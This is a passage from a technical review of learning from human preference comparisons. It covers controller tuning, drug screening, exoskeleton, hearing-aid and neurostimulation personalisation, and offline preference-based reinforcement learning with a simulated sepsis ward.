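When the judge's hidden cost had the same mathematical form as the learned cost, controllers with random weights had an average cost 83% higher than a controller with the true weights. Learning from 20 comparisons reduced this excess to 36%, 400 comparisons reduced it to 4%, and 1,000 reduced it to 1%.

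The second judge preferred trajectories that settled quickly and used a limit on force to break ties, a rule the learned cost could not represent exactly. With 20 comparisons, the program predicted 91% of new answers correctly, against 83% for random weights, but its controller typically took 16 steps to settle, against 10 for random weights. With 1,000 comparisons, it took 8. A model can therefore become better at predicting the judge and still produce a worse controller, so a plant would have to test the controller itself.

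The smaller budgets also leave out some of the comparisons used. For each budget, Krupa and colleagues trained 20 versions of the cost function and kept the one that best predicted a separate set of 500 comparisons. A plant that did the same would need those 500 answers too.

The table gives the number of experiments in each of these studies. For the extruder, each operator's total includes the first 15 samples, which the operators shared.

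| System | Numbers to tune | Experiments | Comparisons | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food extruder | 3 | 30 | 29 | Operator |
| Block-pushing robot | 4 | 30 | 15 | Expert |
| Sealing robot | 8 | 20 | 25 | Operator |
| Reactor (simulated) | 3 | 50 | 49 | Researcher |
| Car (simulated) | 5 | 50 | 49 | Researcher |
| Masses on springs (simulated) | 24 | 50 | 20 to 1,000 | Program |

The researchers fixed most of these budgets in advance, as with the simulated robots, so the budgets are only a rough guide. For fewer than ten settings, 20 to 50 trials is a reasonable first guess.

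None of the three physical machines was on a working production line. The newer work by Menn and colleagues uses mathematical functions and simulated tasks. On a line, the plant has to sell or scrap whatever each trial produces, and the machine has to meet legal safety requirements throughout the search.

### Screening drug candidates

Chemists face a similar choice when they search a library of molecules for possible drugs. Software can estimate how strongly each molecule binds to a target protein, but a strong binder may be toxic or leave the body too quickly. A chemist usually weighs these properties by judgement at the end of the search.

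*Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Drug Discovery* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2025) brings that judgement into the search. The program starts with a random 1% of a library of 100,000 molecules and calculates how strongly each one binds. A chemist compares pairs of promising molecules by their structures and properties. A Gaussian process learns from these comparisons how desirable each combination of properties is, and the program uses it to select the next 0.5% of the library. After ten rounds, the program has examined 6,000 molecules.

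One chemist made 2,200 comparisons in about 10 hours, or one every 16 seconds. Producing a candidate means running a calculation that takes between about 1.4 seconds and 2 minutes on a graphics processor, depending on the software, and needs no attention from the chemist. Judging therefore takes most of the human time, and a search can propose new pairs freely.

To test the method, Dang and colleagues counted how many known drugs it found, including some still in late clinical trials. For EGFR, a protein that some cancer drugs block, it found up to 16 of 37, while a search by binding strength alone found about 8. For DRD2, a dopamine receptor in the brain, it found up to 37 of 58, while the best search by binding strength had found none after about 1,200 molecules. Choosing 6% of the library at random would find about 2 of the EGFR drugs and 3 of the DRD2 drugs on average.

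The gain may not come entirely from the comparisons. The preference-based search used three or four more properties than the search by binding strength, and Dang and colleagues did not test a simple written score with the same properties. They had already confirmed that these properties differ between known drugs and other molecules. A chemist who knows the existing drugs for a target may also recognise their structures or favour molecules that resemble them. Finding a known drug is therefore easier than finding a new one, and the researchers did not test any new candidates in the laboratory.

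## How can a patient tune a device by comparing how it feels?

No sensor measures whether a leg brace feels comfortable, so the wearer has to judge it, and can usually try two settings within a few minutes. This makes many wearable devices good candidates for tuning by comparison.

An exoskeleton is a motorised frame that moves or supports the wearer's limbs. Engineers often tune one to reduce the energy the wearer uses to walk. *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues, 2019) recorded energy use while people walked in Atalante, a lower-body exoskeleton that Wandercraft developed for people with impaired legs. The measurements did not indicate which gaits (walking patterns) the users preferred, because Atalante does the walking and the wearer does not need to make any effort.

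Producing a trial is largely the same work as evaluating it, because the wearer has to walk with a setting to judge it. Walking takes time and is tiring, so the number of settings tried matters more than the number of answers.

Some implants take effect too slowly for patients to compare settings quickly. Deep brain stimulation sends electrical pulses through electrodes in the brain, and doctors use it for some mental disorders when other treatments fail. *In silico development and validation of Bayesian methods* (Nagrale, Yousefi and colleagues, 2023) reports that doctors wait weeks between changing settings and rely on patients' noisy reports. Even at two weeks per setting, trying 20 settings would take 40 weeks. Nagrale and colleagues propose measuring the brain's response instead, which might let doctors test a setting in seconds or minutes.

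### Dueling bandits

In a bandit problem, a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and decides after each pull which machine to play next. In a dueling bandit, the gambler plays two machines at a time and learns only which did better. When a patient tunes a device, the machines are the device's settings, and each duel is the patient's comparison of how two settings feel.

Sui, Yue and Burdick (2017), in *Correlational Dueling Bandits with Application to Clinical Treatment in Large Decision Spaces*, define the gap between two settings as

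$$\epsilon(b_i,b_j)=P(b_i\succ b_j)-\tfrac12$$

If *b*₁ is the best setting, the regret after *T* comparisons is

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\epsilon\big(b_1,b^{(1)}(t)\big)+\epsilon\big(b_1,b^{(2)}(t)\big)\Big]$$

where *b*⁽¹⁾(*t*) and *b*⁽²⁾(*t*) are the two settings in comparison *t*. If the best setting would beat one of them 80% of the time and the other 60% of the time, the comparison adds 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 to the regret. Regret counts every setting tried during the search, but has no term for the one recommended at the end. That suits patients, who have to experience each setting along the way. The definition also assumes that the probabilities never change, which is doubtful for a patient who is getting tired.

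Finding the best of 2,500 unrelated settings takes at least 2,499 comparisons. Sui and colleagues' algorithm, CorrDuel, needs far fewer because each answer also counts, in part, for similar settings. It gives each pair of settings a similarity *r* between 0 and 1. When setting *i* beats setting *j*, the algorithm adds the following amounts to the comparisons *n* and wins *w* of every remaining setting *k* that resembles both:

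$$\Delta n_k=\frac{r_{ik}+r_{jk}}{1+r_{ij}},\qquad \Delta w_k=\Delta n_k\cdot\frac{\log r_{jk}}{\log r_{ik}+\log r_{jk}}$$

Suppose the winner and loser have a similarity of 0.2. A third setting with a similarity of 0.9 to the winner and 0.2 to the loser is credited with 0.92 of a comparison and 0.86 of a win, almost as if it had won the comparison itself. A setting with a similarity of 0.3 to both is credited with about half a comparison and a quarter of a win, which favours neither side.

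CorrDuel picks each pair at random from the remaining settings and drops the worst setting when its win rate is clearly below that of the best. In a simulation with 2,500 settings, Sui and colleagues allowed 100 comparisons, enough to try at most 200 settings. CorrDuel's choices improved much faster than those of three algorithms that treat settings as unrelated. However, the simulated quality varied smoothly between neighbouring settings, as CorrDuel requires.

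### Spinal cord stimulation

Sui and colleagues developed CorrDuel for people with paralysed legs. Electrical pulses from electrodes over the lower spinal cord can help some of them stand and bear their full weight, but the best pattern of pulses differs from patient to patient. The 16-channel implant allows about 43 million configurations. Clinical knowledge reduced these to between a thousand and ten thousand, which is still too many to test.

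The study included two patients and 414 comparisons. In each trial of about five minutes, the patient tried to stand under one pattern of stimulation, with a trainer on either side. If each comparison needed one new trial, the trials would take about 35 hours in total. CorrDuel chose the electrode patterns, while the team exhaustively searched a narrow range of pulse frequencies and strengths.

Physicians, not the patients, judged which attempt at standing was better. They relied on judgement because neither video motion capture nor recordings of muscle activity gave a consistent measure of standing.

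Sui and colleagues compared the algorithm's list of good patterns for one patient with the list clinicians found by hand. The algorithm's list contained all of the clinicians' patterns and some others that also worked well. Sui and colleagues conclude that the algorithm did no worse than specialised physicians. This is encouraging, but a longer list is more likely to include everything on a shorter one, and the study did not randomly assign patients to the algorithm or to manual tuning.

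The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) also describes an earlier method that Sui and Burdick published in 2014 for the same treatment. Their method learns from a ranking of several stimulation periods instead of single pairs, which gives more information per period of standing.

### Choosing the next gait

In the exoskeleton studies, the wearers were the judges. The 2019 method, CoSpar, uses a Gaussian process to estimate the quality of every combination of settings. Six settings with ten values each give a million combinations, which is too many estimates to update while someone waits in an exoskeleton.

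Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, solved this with LineCoSpar, which considers only one line through the space of settings at a time:

1. The program takes the gait it currently rates best and draws a line through it in a random direction. Moving along the line might make the steps longer and narrower, for example.
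2. It estimates the quality of evenly spaced gaits on the line, and of all gaits that the user has already tried or suggested.
3. It draws one plausible quality function at random from the Gaussian process and selects the gait that is best under that function.
4. The user walks with this gait and says whether it is better or worse than the previous one, or gives no preference.
5. The user can also suggest a change, such as a longer step. The program records this as a preference for the suggested gait over the one just tried, although the user has not yet walked with it.
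6. The program updates its estimates and draws a new line through the gait it now rates best.

With ten points on each line, the program considers at most 68 gaits on the 30th trial. The random draw in step 3 is the same idea that Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use for whole policies.

The user compares each new gait only with the previous one, because users in the 2019 study had difficulty remembering more than two trials at once. The suggestions in step 5 partly make up for the limited information in these comparisons. In simulations with six settings, the suggestions helped LineCoSpar reach good gaits within about 20 trials.

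### How well the learned preferences held up

In *ROIAL*, Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020) used the same exoskeleton but aimed to map a user's preferences over the whole range of acceptable gaits, instead of finding only the best one. The table summarises the main experiments with Atalante. All the users were able-bodied.

| Method | Users | Settings | Trials for learning, per user | Later test |
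|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSpar | 3 | Step length | 20 | All 3 users ranked three gaits as predicted |
| LineCoSpar | 6 | Step length, duration, width and height; pelvis roll and pitch | 30 | Users preferred the tuned gait to a random one in 20 of 24 comparisons |
| ROIAL | 3 | Step length and duration; pelvis roll and pitch | 30 | Most ratings were within one category of the prediction |

In the CoSpar test, three users walked with the gaits that the model rated highest, average and lowest, and ranked them without knowing which was which. All three rankings matched the model's, which would happen by chance only once in 216 times. However, it is fairly easy to tell the highest-rated step length from the lowest-rated. One user also tuned step length together with step duration, and then with step width, and those rankings matched the model's too.

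Users preferred the gait tuned with LineCoSpar to a random gait in 83% of comparisons overall, but the results varied widely between users. Four chose the tuned gait in all four comparisons, one chose it in three, and one chose it only once. A random gait is also a weak baseline, so these results do not show that the tuned gait was close to the best. Each session took about two hours, including an hour of preparation.

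Tucker and colleagues also tested whether a formula could predict the users' answers. A formula that favoured dynamic walking predicted every answer from two users but only an eighth of the answers from another user. A formula that favoured static stability predicted all of that other user's answers. If an engineer had used either formula as the reward for everyone, it would have suited some users badly.

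ROIAL asked users to rate every gait as very bad, bad, neutral or good, and comparisons between gaits were optional. The ratings helped it avoid gaits that users would probably find very bad. Each user tried 30 of the 1,750 possible gaits, then 10 more in a test.

Predicting a rating to within one category is a lenient standard on a four-category scale. A program that always predicted "neutral" would meet it unless the user answered "very bad", and gaits that the model predicted would be very bad were deliberately left out of the test. Li and colleagues also found the ratings noisy.

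Both groups say they still need to test people with paraplegia, whose preferences probably differ. Some of these patients have little feeling in their legs, so they may have to judge a gait by other cues, such as balance or pressure on the upper body.

### Newer exoskeleton trials

Experiments in 2026 were faster, but they too involved only healthy people. In *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tuned six numbers that describe how a hip exoskeleton pushes the leg during each stride. Five users made 20 comparisons per session, each between two new settings. Sessions averaged about 21 minutes, including the final test.

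The program chose most of its candidate settings near those it already rated highly. In the final tests, users preferred the tuned setting to a random one 90.7% of the time. They chose the tuned setting less often when the random one was similar, as expected if people have an indifference threshold.

In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let wearers search for settings themselves. Eleven people with no experience of exoskeletons used a thumbstick to adjust four timings of a hip exoskeleton while they walked. They took an average of 10.9 minutes to find a setting they liked and tried a median of 30.5 settings.

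This raises the question of whether an algorithm is needed. Self-tuning was quicker than Liu and colleagues' sessions, but it involved fewer settings and a different device, and neither study compared the two approaches directly. The wearers did not search very systematically. They changed only one timing in 97.5% of their adjustments, and some explored a timing in only one direction from its starting value. An algorithm would probably help most when many settings depend on each other. Schäfer and colleagues recommend that a program guide the search while the user gives feedback.

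A setting that feels right on a slow walk may feel wrong on a fast one. Liu and colleagues therefore tuned the settings separately at three walking speeds, and their controller estimates the wearer's speed and adjusts its pushes to match. This multiplies the number of trials. Baek, Park and Kim (2026), in *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, instead add the situation, here walking speed, as an input to the Gaussian process, so an answer at 1.25 metres per second also informs the estimates for 1 and 1.5 metres per second. Both methods produce a small policy that chooses the setting based on the wearer's speed.

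Six healthy adults used an ankle exoskeleton and six used an elbow exoskeleton, with three people using both. Each ankle user tried 101 settings at each of three speeds. When Baek and colleagues gave their method only five of these trials per speed, its estimates had a correlation of 0.72 with those from the full data, compared with 0.64 when they treated each speed separately. They would have needed about eight trials per speed to do as well with the speeds treated separately.

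For the elbow, where the situations differed in weight and amount of prior exercise, the method saved only one trial in six. In simulations, sharing answers made the estimates worse when preferences in neighbouring situations had little in common. Baek and colleagues used only recorded answers, so they have not yet shown that the method helps someone find a better setting during a session.

### Hearing aids, retinal implants and brain stimulation

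Hearing researchers have used paired comparisons for nearly half a century. According to *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches for the Personalization of Amplification*, they like the method because it is simple and relies little on the listener's memory for sounds.

*Personalization of Hearing Aid Fitting Based on Adaptive Dynamic Range Optimization* describes a test with ten participants. In an online training session, a program used a form of inverse reinforcement learning to learn how loud each person wanted sounds to be in five frequency bands. Participants preferred the personalised fitting to the standard one by a factor of about ten on average, and understood speech no worse with it. Such an average can be misleading, because a few people who almost always choose the same fitting can raise it a lot.

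Clinics rarely tune devices this way. *Preferred Strength of Noise Reduction for Normally Hearing and Hearing-Impaired Listeners* cites a survey of 251 audiologists in which 58% used the manufacturer's defaults to set noise reduction in hearing aids and 38% relied on their own expertise. The study attributes this to the time that comparisons take. It tested every pair of settings, which would take 28 comparisons for eight settings. Asking only about informative pairs could shorten the procedure. The researchers who tested the personalised fitting are also planning a smartphone app so that people can do the comparisons outside the clinic.

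For implants that restore some sight, the evidence comes from sighted people. A retinal implant stimulates the eye electrically to produce spots of light called phosphenes. A program called an encoder turns an image into the electrical pulses. In *Evaluating Deep Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Retinal Implants Using Sighted Participants*, Schoinas, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) showed simulated phosphenes from two competing encoders to sighted participants and used their choices to tune the encoder.

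The experiment included one condition with standard settings, one with wrong assumptions about stimulation thresholds, and one with simulated eyes outside the range the encoder was designed for. Schoinas and colleagues consider the approach viable, but they found important differences between the choices of people and simulated judges. These differences are a reason for caution about the many experiments elsewhere in the field that use only scripted judges.

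*Efficacy and safety of single-trajectory posterior subthalamic area and subthalamic nucleus* reports on six people who received deep brain stimulation for dystonic tremor, shaking that accompanies abnormal muscle contractions. A neurologist prepared three programs for each patient, one for each of two brain areas and one for both together. Over two months, patients switched between the programs at home and kept each for at least a week. Five chose the combined program and one chose stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus alone.

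The study used no learning algorithm, and with only three options it didn't need one. It does show that patients can compare settings over weeks if a clinician first narrows the choice to a few safe ones. In *Semi-automated approaches to optimize deep brain stimulation parameters in Parkinson’s disease*, Louie, Petrucci and colleagues (2021) used Bayesian optimisation because manual adjustment is slow and open to clinician bias. They expect newer electrodes with more segments to make manual adjustment even slower.

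### Fatigue, adaptation and order

A person can get tired between comparisons, which can affect their answers. To limit this effect, Liu and colleagues gave users a five-minute break after every 15 minutes of walking and kept each day's experiment under two hours.

Baek and colleagues tried to measure that effect. Before some of the elbow tests, participants lifted a weight up to 30 times without help. In those tests, they tended to prefer stronger assistance that started earlier. However, the tests without prior exercise always came first, so experience with the device could also explain the change.

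People also adapt to a device. Schäfer and colleagues cite a study in which users walked for about 109 minutes, spread over several days, before further training stopped significantly reducing their energy use. Their own participants practiced for only about five minutes before tuning, so they were still new to the device when they made their choices. A clinic would do well to repeat the comparisons after a week or two.

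The order of the settings can also influence answers. Baek and colleagues suspect that strong pushes at an uncomfortable moment made some users of the ankle device wary of strong assistance in later trials. Li and colleagues say the order of the gaits may have biased their ratings. Randomizing the order helps, as does repeating an early setting at the end to check whether the user judges it the same way.

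In Baek and colleagues' procedure, if a user preferred a setting they had rated lower, the experimenters asked again until the answers agreed, and kept only the final answers. This gives cleaner data, but real users would be less consistent than the recorded answers suggest.

*Shortcomings of human-in-the-loop optimization of an ankle-foot prosthesis emulator* describes a case in which one participant's comparisons led a search away from a better setting. The participant walked with each setting for 23 seconds and said whether it was better or worse than the last. At the end, the participant could try the tuned setting, a generic one and the starting one in any order, and liked the starting one best.

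One case doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show why a final test should include the original setting, which the patient would otherwise keep. The final tests of LineCoSpar and of Liu and colleagues' method used only random settings for comparison. A method could pass such a test and still leave the wearer worse off than before.

### Placebo and clinical benefit

A placebo effect could arise if people prefer a setting because they believe it is the personalised one. Tucker and colleagues and Liu and colleagues reduced this risk by not telling users when the final test began. In the tremor study, patients who knew that one program stimulated both brain areas may have expected more from it. The exoskeleton studies do not measure the size of such effects. Researchers would need to label settings falsely or include a sham personalisation to measure it.

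A patient may honestly and consistently prefer a setting that is not the best one for their health. Walking efficiency is the outcome with the most evidence. In Schäfer and colleagues' study, energy use was 16.6% lower with the preferred setting than with the motors exerting no torque. They estimate a reduction of about 13% compared with not wearing the exoskeleton, which is within the range found by earlier studies that tuned hip exoskeletons in other ways.

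The preferred settings did not seem to be exactly the most efficient ones. Moving any one of the four timings by up to 8% of a stride made no significant difference to energy use. The wearers had probably weighed comfort as well, or energy use may change too little over that range for people to notice. Even with the assistance they had chosen, their sense of control over their movements fell from 0.80 to 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1.

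These were healthy people on a treadmill, for whom the more comfortable settings were largely also the more efficient ones. In rehabilitation, comfort and benefit could conflict, because a patient may prefer a setting where the device does most of the work when the muscles need exercise. A clinic could let the patient choose among settings that meet a clinical requirement, as the neurologist did by setting safe ranges within which the tremor patients could adjust the strength of stimulation.

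## How can a policy be learned without experimenting on patients or plant?

A patient in intensive care can't stop a treatment the way a person who dislikes an exoskeleton setting can stop walking. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) explain in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the timing, dose and combination of treatments are critical in intensive care, and that a wrong decision can lead to severe complications or death. A learner that began with random doses, as many learners do in simulation, would harm patients long before it had a useful policy.

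Costly equipment poses a milder version of the problem, because experimental runs can damage a mould and take up production time.

Offline reinforcement learning learns a policy from recorded data, without trying new actions on patients or plant. Hospitals and plants already produce such records in their normal work, so only the judge's answers still have to be collected.

### What records can and cannot teach

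A hospital's records show which treatments patients received and how their condition changed afterwards. A program can use these records to estimate the dynamics, meaning the probabilities of moving from one state to the next under each action.

The records need not contain a complete example of what the judge wants, because the learner can join pieces of different trajectories. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) demonstrated this with a simulated cart that carries a hinged pole. In 1,000 recorded trajectories of random movement, the pole was balanced and in view for an average of 23 out of 200 steps. A policy learned from comparisons of these records balanced it for 111 steps.

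Records can't show what happens after actions nobody took. If operators have always kept the melt temperature between 225 and 240 °C, they can't reliably predict from their records what would happen at 260 °C. Records can also mislead about the actions they do cover. If doctors give a drug mainly to patients who look worse than their readings suggest, patients on the drug may die more often than other patients with the same readings, even if the drug helps. This problem is called confounding, and Oberst and Sontag (2019) list it in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* among the difficulties of judging a new policy from existing data.

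Coverage describes how well the records represent what the best policy would do. A simple measure is the ratio

$$C=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^{*}(s,a)}{d^{\text{rec}}(s,a)}$$

where *d*\* is the share of steps in which the best policy would be in state *s* and take action *a*, and *d*ʳᵉᶜ is the share of such steps in the records. A low ratio means good coverage. If the best insulin policy gave a large dose after a very high reading in 20% of its steps, and only 2% of the recorded steps were of this kind, the ratio would be at least 10. If there were none in the records, it would be infinite.

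Records can also be too uniform. When Pace and colleagues varied the records in a small test problem, learning worked best with trajectories that were close to the best policy but not all identical. If every trajectory followed the best path, the ratio had its ideal value of 1, but the judge had no differences to compare. Records from a ward that treats every patient by one strict protocol would have the same problem.

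Pessimism means lowering the estimated value of actions for which there is little data. Suppose 1,000 recorded patients received the usual treatment and 850 survived, while two patients received a rare treatment and both survived. A learner that went by the averages would choose the rare treatment, with 100% survival against 85%. A pessimistic learner could instead use the lowest survival rate that is plausible at 95% confidence. That rate is about 83% for the usual treatment and 22% for the rare one, so this learner would choose the usual treatment.

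This caution can also lead to a worse choice. In an example from Pace and colleagues, one action succeeds 80% of the time and another 40%. The learned model estimates 50% for both, with a possible error of 40 percentage points for the better action and 10 for the other. A pessimistic learner compares the worst cases, 10% and 40%, so it picks the worse action and succeeds half as often as it could.

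### Comparing recorded trajectories

The first approach to combine offline learning with requests for comparisons was OPRL, short for offline preference-based reward learning. An early version appeared in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) under the name OPAL. It works as follows:

1. The program cuts the recorded trajectories into segments and forms many candidate pairs.
2. It trains several reward models on the answers collected so far.
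3. It picks a pair at random, or the pair with the most disagreement between the models or the highest information gain.
4. The judge compares the two segments, and steps 2 to 4 repeat until the budget runs out.
5. The reward models assign a reward to every recorded step, and an ordinary offline algorithm learns a policy from the result.

In the easier of two simulated mazes, 15 comparisons chosen largely by disagreement were enough to train a policy that came close to one trained on the true reward, but they were not enough in the harder maze. Choosing by disagreement worked better than choosing at random in both mazes, but random choice worked best in a traffic-merging task. Each result is an average of only three training runs.

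A scripted judge gave most of the answers, but Shin and colleagues also recruited six people, who each answered 100 comparisons. In the harder maze, the best policy trained on human answers scored 122.6, compared with 134.6 for one trained on the true reward. All six people also taught the program to circle an open maze, although no recorded trajectory contained a full circuit.

Shin and colleagues also found that policies can often do well on the usual tests of offline learning without informative rewards, which is a serious problem with those tests. When they replaced every reward in 17 standard sets of records with zero or the same constant, the learned policies kept more than 80% of the gain from the true reward in 12 of the 17. On one hopping task, the policy trained on the constant reward scored slightly higher than the one trained on the true reward, 1,193 against 1,152.

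This happens because many offline algorithms stay close to the recorded behaviour. When the reward is zero everywhere, the algorithm that Shin and colleagues used copies the records, which works well if a competent policy produced them. In a hospital with good doctors, a learned policy might likewise perform well by imitating them, even if it had learned nothing from the comparisons. Any test of offline preference learning should therefore include a policy trained with a reward of zero.

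### Comparing simulated trajectories

In OPRL, people can only compare trajectories that have already been recorded. Pace and colleagues built a small problem in which every recorded trajectory passes through the same bad state. Comparing two of these trajectories reveals little about how bad that state is, because both include it. Similarly, if every recorded patient had an unpleasant procedure, comparing the records would not show how much clinicians want to avoid it.

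Their own method, Sim-OPRL, simulates new trajectories for the judge to compare:

1. The program trains five models of the dynamics on different samples of the records. Where their predictions differ, it treats the dynamics as uncertain.
2. It trains five reward models on the answers so far.
3. For each reward model, it computes the policy that would be best under the learned dynamics, with a penalty for entering uncertain territory. These are the policies that could still be best.
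4. It simulates ten trajectories under each of these policies and finds the pair, from two different policies, whose outcome the reward models disagree about most.
5. The judge compares the two simulated trajectories, and the program returns to step 2.
6. When the budget runs out, the program computes a final policy that is pessimistic about both the dynamics and the reward.

Step 3 follows the same principle as the method of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, but the policies run in a learned model instead of on a real system.

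During questioning, Sim-OPRL is optimistic about the reward, judging each candidate policy under the reward model that favours it. This is safe because a wrong guess uses up only one question, and the answer corrects it. Sim-OPRL is pessimistic about the dynamics because the answers can't correct errors in the dynamics model. If the records don't show what a very high dose does, asking a clinician to judge an imagined patient who received one wastes a question, since the final policy will have to avoid that dose anyway.

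After the last question, nobody can correct the reward either. The final policy therefore maximises the expected total of a more cautious reward,

$$\hat R-(\lambda_T u_T+\lambda_R u_R)$$

where *R̂* is the average of the reward models, *u*_R and *u*_T measure how much the reward models and the dynamics models disagree, and the two λs set the degree of caution. Pace and colleagues chose the λs themselves, because theory doesn't supply usable values. In their small test problem, performance fell when they removed the pessimism from either the simulation or the final policy, and also when they removed the optimism about reward.

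### How errors in the dynamics add to the questions

Pace and colleagues prove a limit on how far the final policy falls short of the best one. With probability 1 − δ,

$$V^{*}-V^{\hat\pi}\;\le\;\underbrace{H R_{\max}C_T\sqrt{\frac{c_T L_T}{N_o}}}_{\text{dynamics}}\;+\;\underbrace{2\kappa\sqrt{\frac{c_R L_R}{N_p}}}_{\text{comparisons}}$$

*V*\* is the expected total reward of the best policy and *V* with π̂ that of the learned one.

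The first term is the error from imperfect dynamics. It grows with the number of steps *H*, the largest possible total reward *R*_max and a coverage coefficient *C*_T, which is never larger than the ratio defined earlier. It shrinks as the number of recorded steps *N*ₒ increases.

The second term is the error from having only *N*ₚ comparisons. The factor κ is large when trajectories can differ greatly in reward, because the judge is then almost certain to prefer the one with the higher reward, and the answer reveals little about the size of the difference. *L*_T and *L*_R grow slowly with the variety of models under consideration and the confidence required, and *c*_T and *c*_R are constants.

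The corresponding limit for OPRL has an extra factor in its second term. This factor measures how poorly the recorded pairs cover the preferences that matter for the best policy, and it can be very large. Sim-OPRL removes it by collecting human judgements on policies that could be best.

The two terms share one budget. If the hospital can tolerate a total error ε and the dynamics already account for ε_T, the comparisons have to bring their own error below ε − ε_T. The number of comparisons is therefore proportional to

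$$\frac{1}{(\varepsilon-\varepsilon_T)^2}$$

Suppose a hospital accepts a survival rate up to 4 percentage points below the best achievable. If errors in the dynamics model account for 2 of those points, the error from the comparisons must be at most 2 points instead of 4, which requires four times as many comparisons.

| Share of tolerated error used by the dynamics | Comparisons needed, relative to perfect dynamics |
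|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| One quarter | 1.8 |
| Half | 4 |
| Three quarters | 16 |
| Nine tenths | 100 |

More records can therefore reduce the number of comparisons the judge has to make. Having four times as many records of the same kind halves the dynamics term. For the hospital in the example, this would reduce the multiplier from 4 to 1.8, saving more than half of the comparisons. This is worthwhile for a hospital with a large archive and few free clinicians.

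The formula gives a number of comparisons that is enough to guarantee a result, though a learner may, with luck, need fewer. Pace and colleagues show that errors in the dynamics and the reward can cancel out, so the total error can be smaller than ε_T. The analysis of *OPRIDE* also splits the error into an offline term and a preference term. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) proves an upper bound for another pessimistic learner, which can switch from total scores to comparisons by changing only the loss function of its reward model.

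### A simulated sepsis ward

Pace and colleagues tested Sim-OPRL on five problems, including a simulator of sepsis patients designed by Oberst and Sontag. A patient's state consists of heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen level and glucose, each recorded in coarse levels such as low, normal and high, along with whether the patient has diabetes and which treatments are already in use. There are 1,440 such states. The policy can switch antibiotics, mechanical ventilation and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) on or off at each of up to 20 steps.

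Each treatment changes the readings with fixed probabilities. Antibiotics bring a high heart rate back to normal 50% of the time, and ventilation corrects a low oxygen level 70% of the time. Vasopressors raise low blood pressure to normal 70% of the time in patients without diabetes and 50% of the time in patients with diabetes, where they can also raise glucose. Readings drift up or down at random unless a treatment has just affected them. A patient with three or more abnormal readings dies.

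The records contained 10,000 simulated patients. The answers came from a scripted judge with access to the true reward (+1 for survival, −1 for death). The table shows how many comparisons each method needed to score within 20 points of the best policy on a 0–100 scale. The last column is for a method that can try new policies in the true simulator.

| Problem | Recorded pairs, random | Recorded pairs, most uncertain | Sim-OPRL | Live interaction |
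|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test problem | 32 | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Grid with obstacles | 105 | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four-room maze | 92 | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| Simulated running | 108 | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis | Not reached | 642 | 225 | 75 |

For sepsis, Sim-OPRL needed about a third as many comparisons as uncertainty sampling of the records. If a clinician took two minutes per pair, the judging would take 7.5 hours instead of 21. These figures are approximate because they are based on averages over six experiments, and the program collected answers in batches of 100.

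Live interaction cut the number of comparisons needed by a further two-thirds, but a hospital can't use it because the method deliberately runs policies whose merits are uncertain. It ran ten patients under each candidate policy before choosing which two to compare.

The sepsis test was easier than a real ward, partly because its records came from a nearly optimal policy that took a random action 10% of the time. The records therefore covered good treatment well and also contained some variety. The policy that produced the records can affect how many comparisons are needed. In Pace and colleagues' experiments with simulated running, Sim-OPRL needed 30 comparisons when the records came from partly expert policies and 50 when they came from a random one.

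The judge's reward also depended only on survival, which hospitals already record, so the judge added no new information. Comparisons would be more useful for trade-offs, such as between survival and lasting damage from treatment, but the simulator includes no such trade-offs. The results also don't include a policy trained with a reward of zero, which might have come close to the target without any comparisons because the records were so good.

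### Getting by with fewer answers

Two later methods try to learn from even fewer answers. *LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) also simulates new trajectories with a learned model of the dynamics, but uses three reward models to compare most of the pairs. Like SURF, it treats confident predictions as answers. It keeps a prediction only if the three models' average confidence is above 85% or 95%, depending on the task, and they roughly agree.

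The table gives average scores, where 100 is the level of an expert policy. CQL and IQL are two standard offline algorithms, each with its own way of avoiding unfamiliar actions. For the walking, hopping and running tasks, people gave the answers.

| Tasks | 2,000 answers | 100 answers | 100 answers with LEASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, hopping and running, CQL | 64.5 | 59.4 | 64.4 |
| Walking, hopping and running, IQL | 77.9 | 65.2 | 66.4 |
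| Robot hand, CQL | 63.0 | 59.4 | 61.5 |
| Robot hand, IQL | 70.1 | 67.1 | 71.3 |

LEASE made up almost all of the performance difference between 100 and 2,000 answers on the first group of tasks when used with CQL, but less than a tenth of it with IQL. Screening the predictions helped only modestly. On three robot-hand tasks, it raised the share of correct labels from 85.4% to 87.4%, so about one in eight was still wrong.

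Liu and colleagues also tried just 20 answers, and the CQL average for walking, hopping and running fell only from 64.4 to 63.6. They attribute this to the simplicity of the rewards. Shin and colleagues' result suggests another explanation, that the answers may have mattered little. With their algorithm, a constant reward did about as well as the true one on several record sets of the same kind.

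*OPRIDE* goes back to comparing recorded trajectories but changes how it selects them. It trains several value functions, each of which predicts total future reward under a different reward model. For two trajectories and two value functions *V*₁ and *V*₂, it computes

$$\Big|\big(V_1(\tau_1)-V_2(\tau_1)\big)-\big(V_1(\tau_2)-V_2(\tau_2)\big)\Big|$$

and asks about the pair with the largest result. If one value function rates the two trajectories at 10 and 4 and the other at 5 and 9, the result is |5 − (−5)| = 10. The first strongly favours one trajectory and the second favours the other, so the answer will count against one of them. If the value functions differed by 5 on both trajectories, the result would be 0, because they would agree on the difference between the two.

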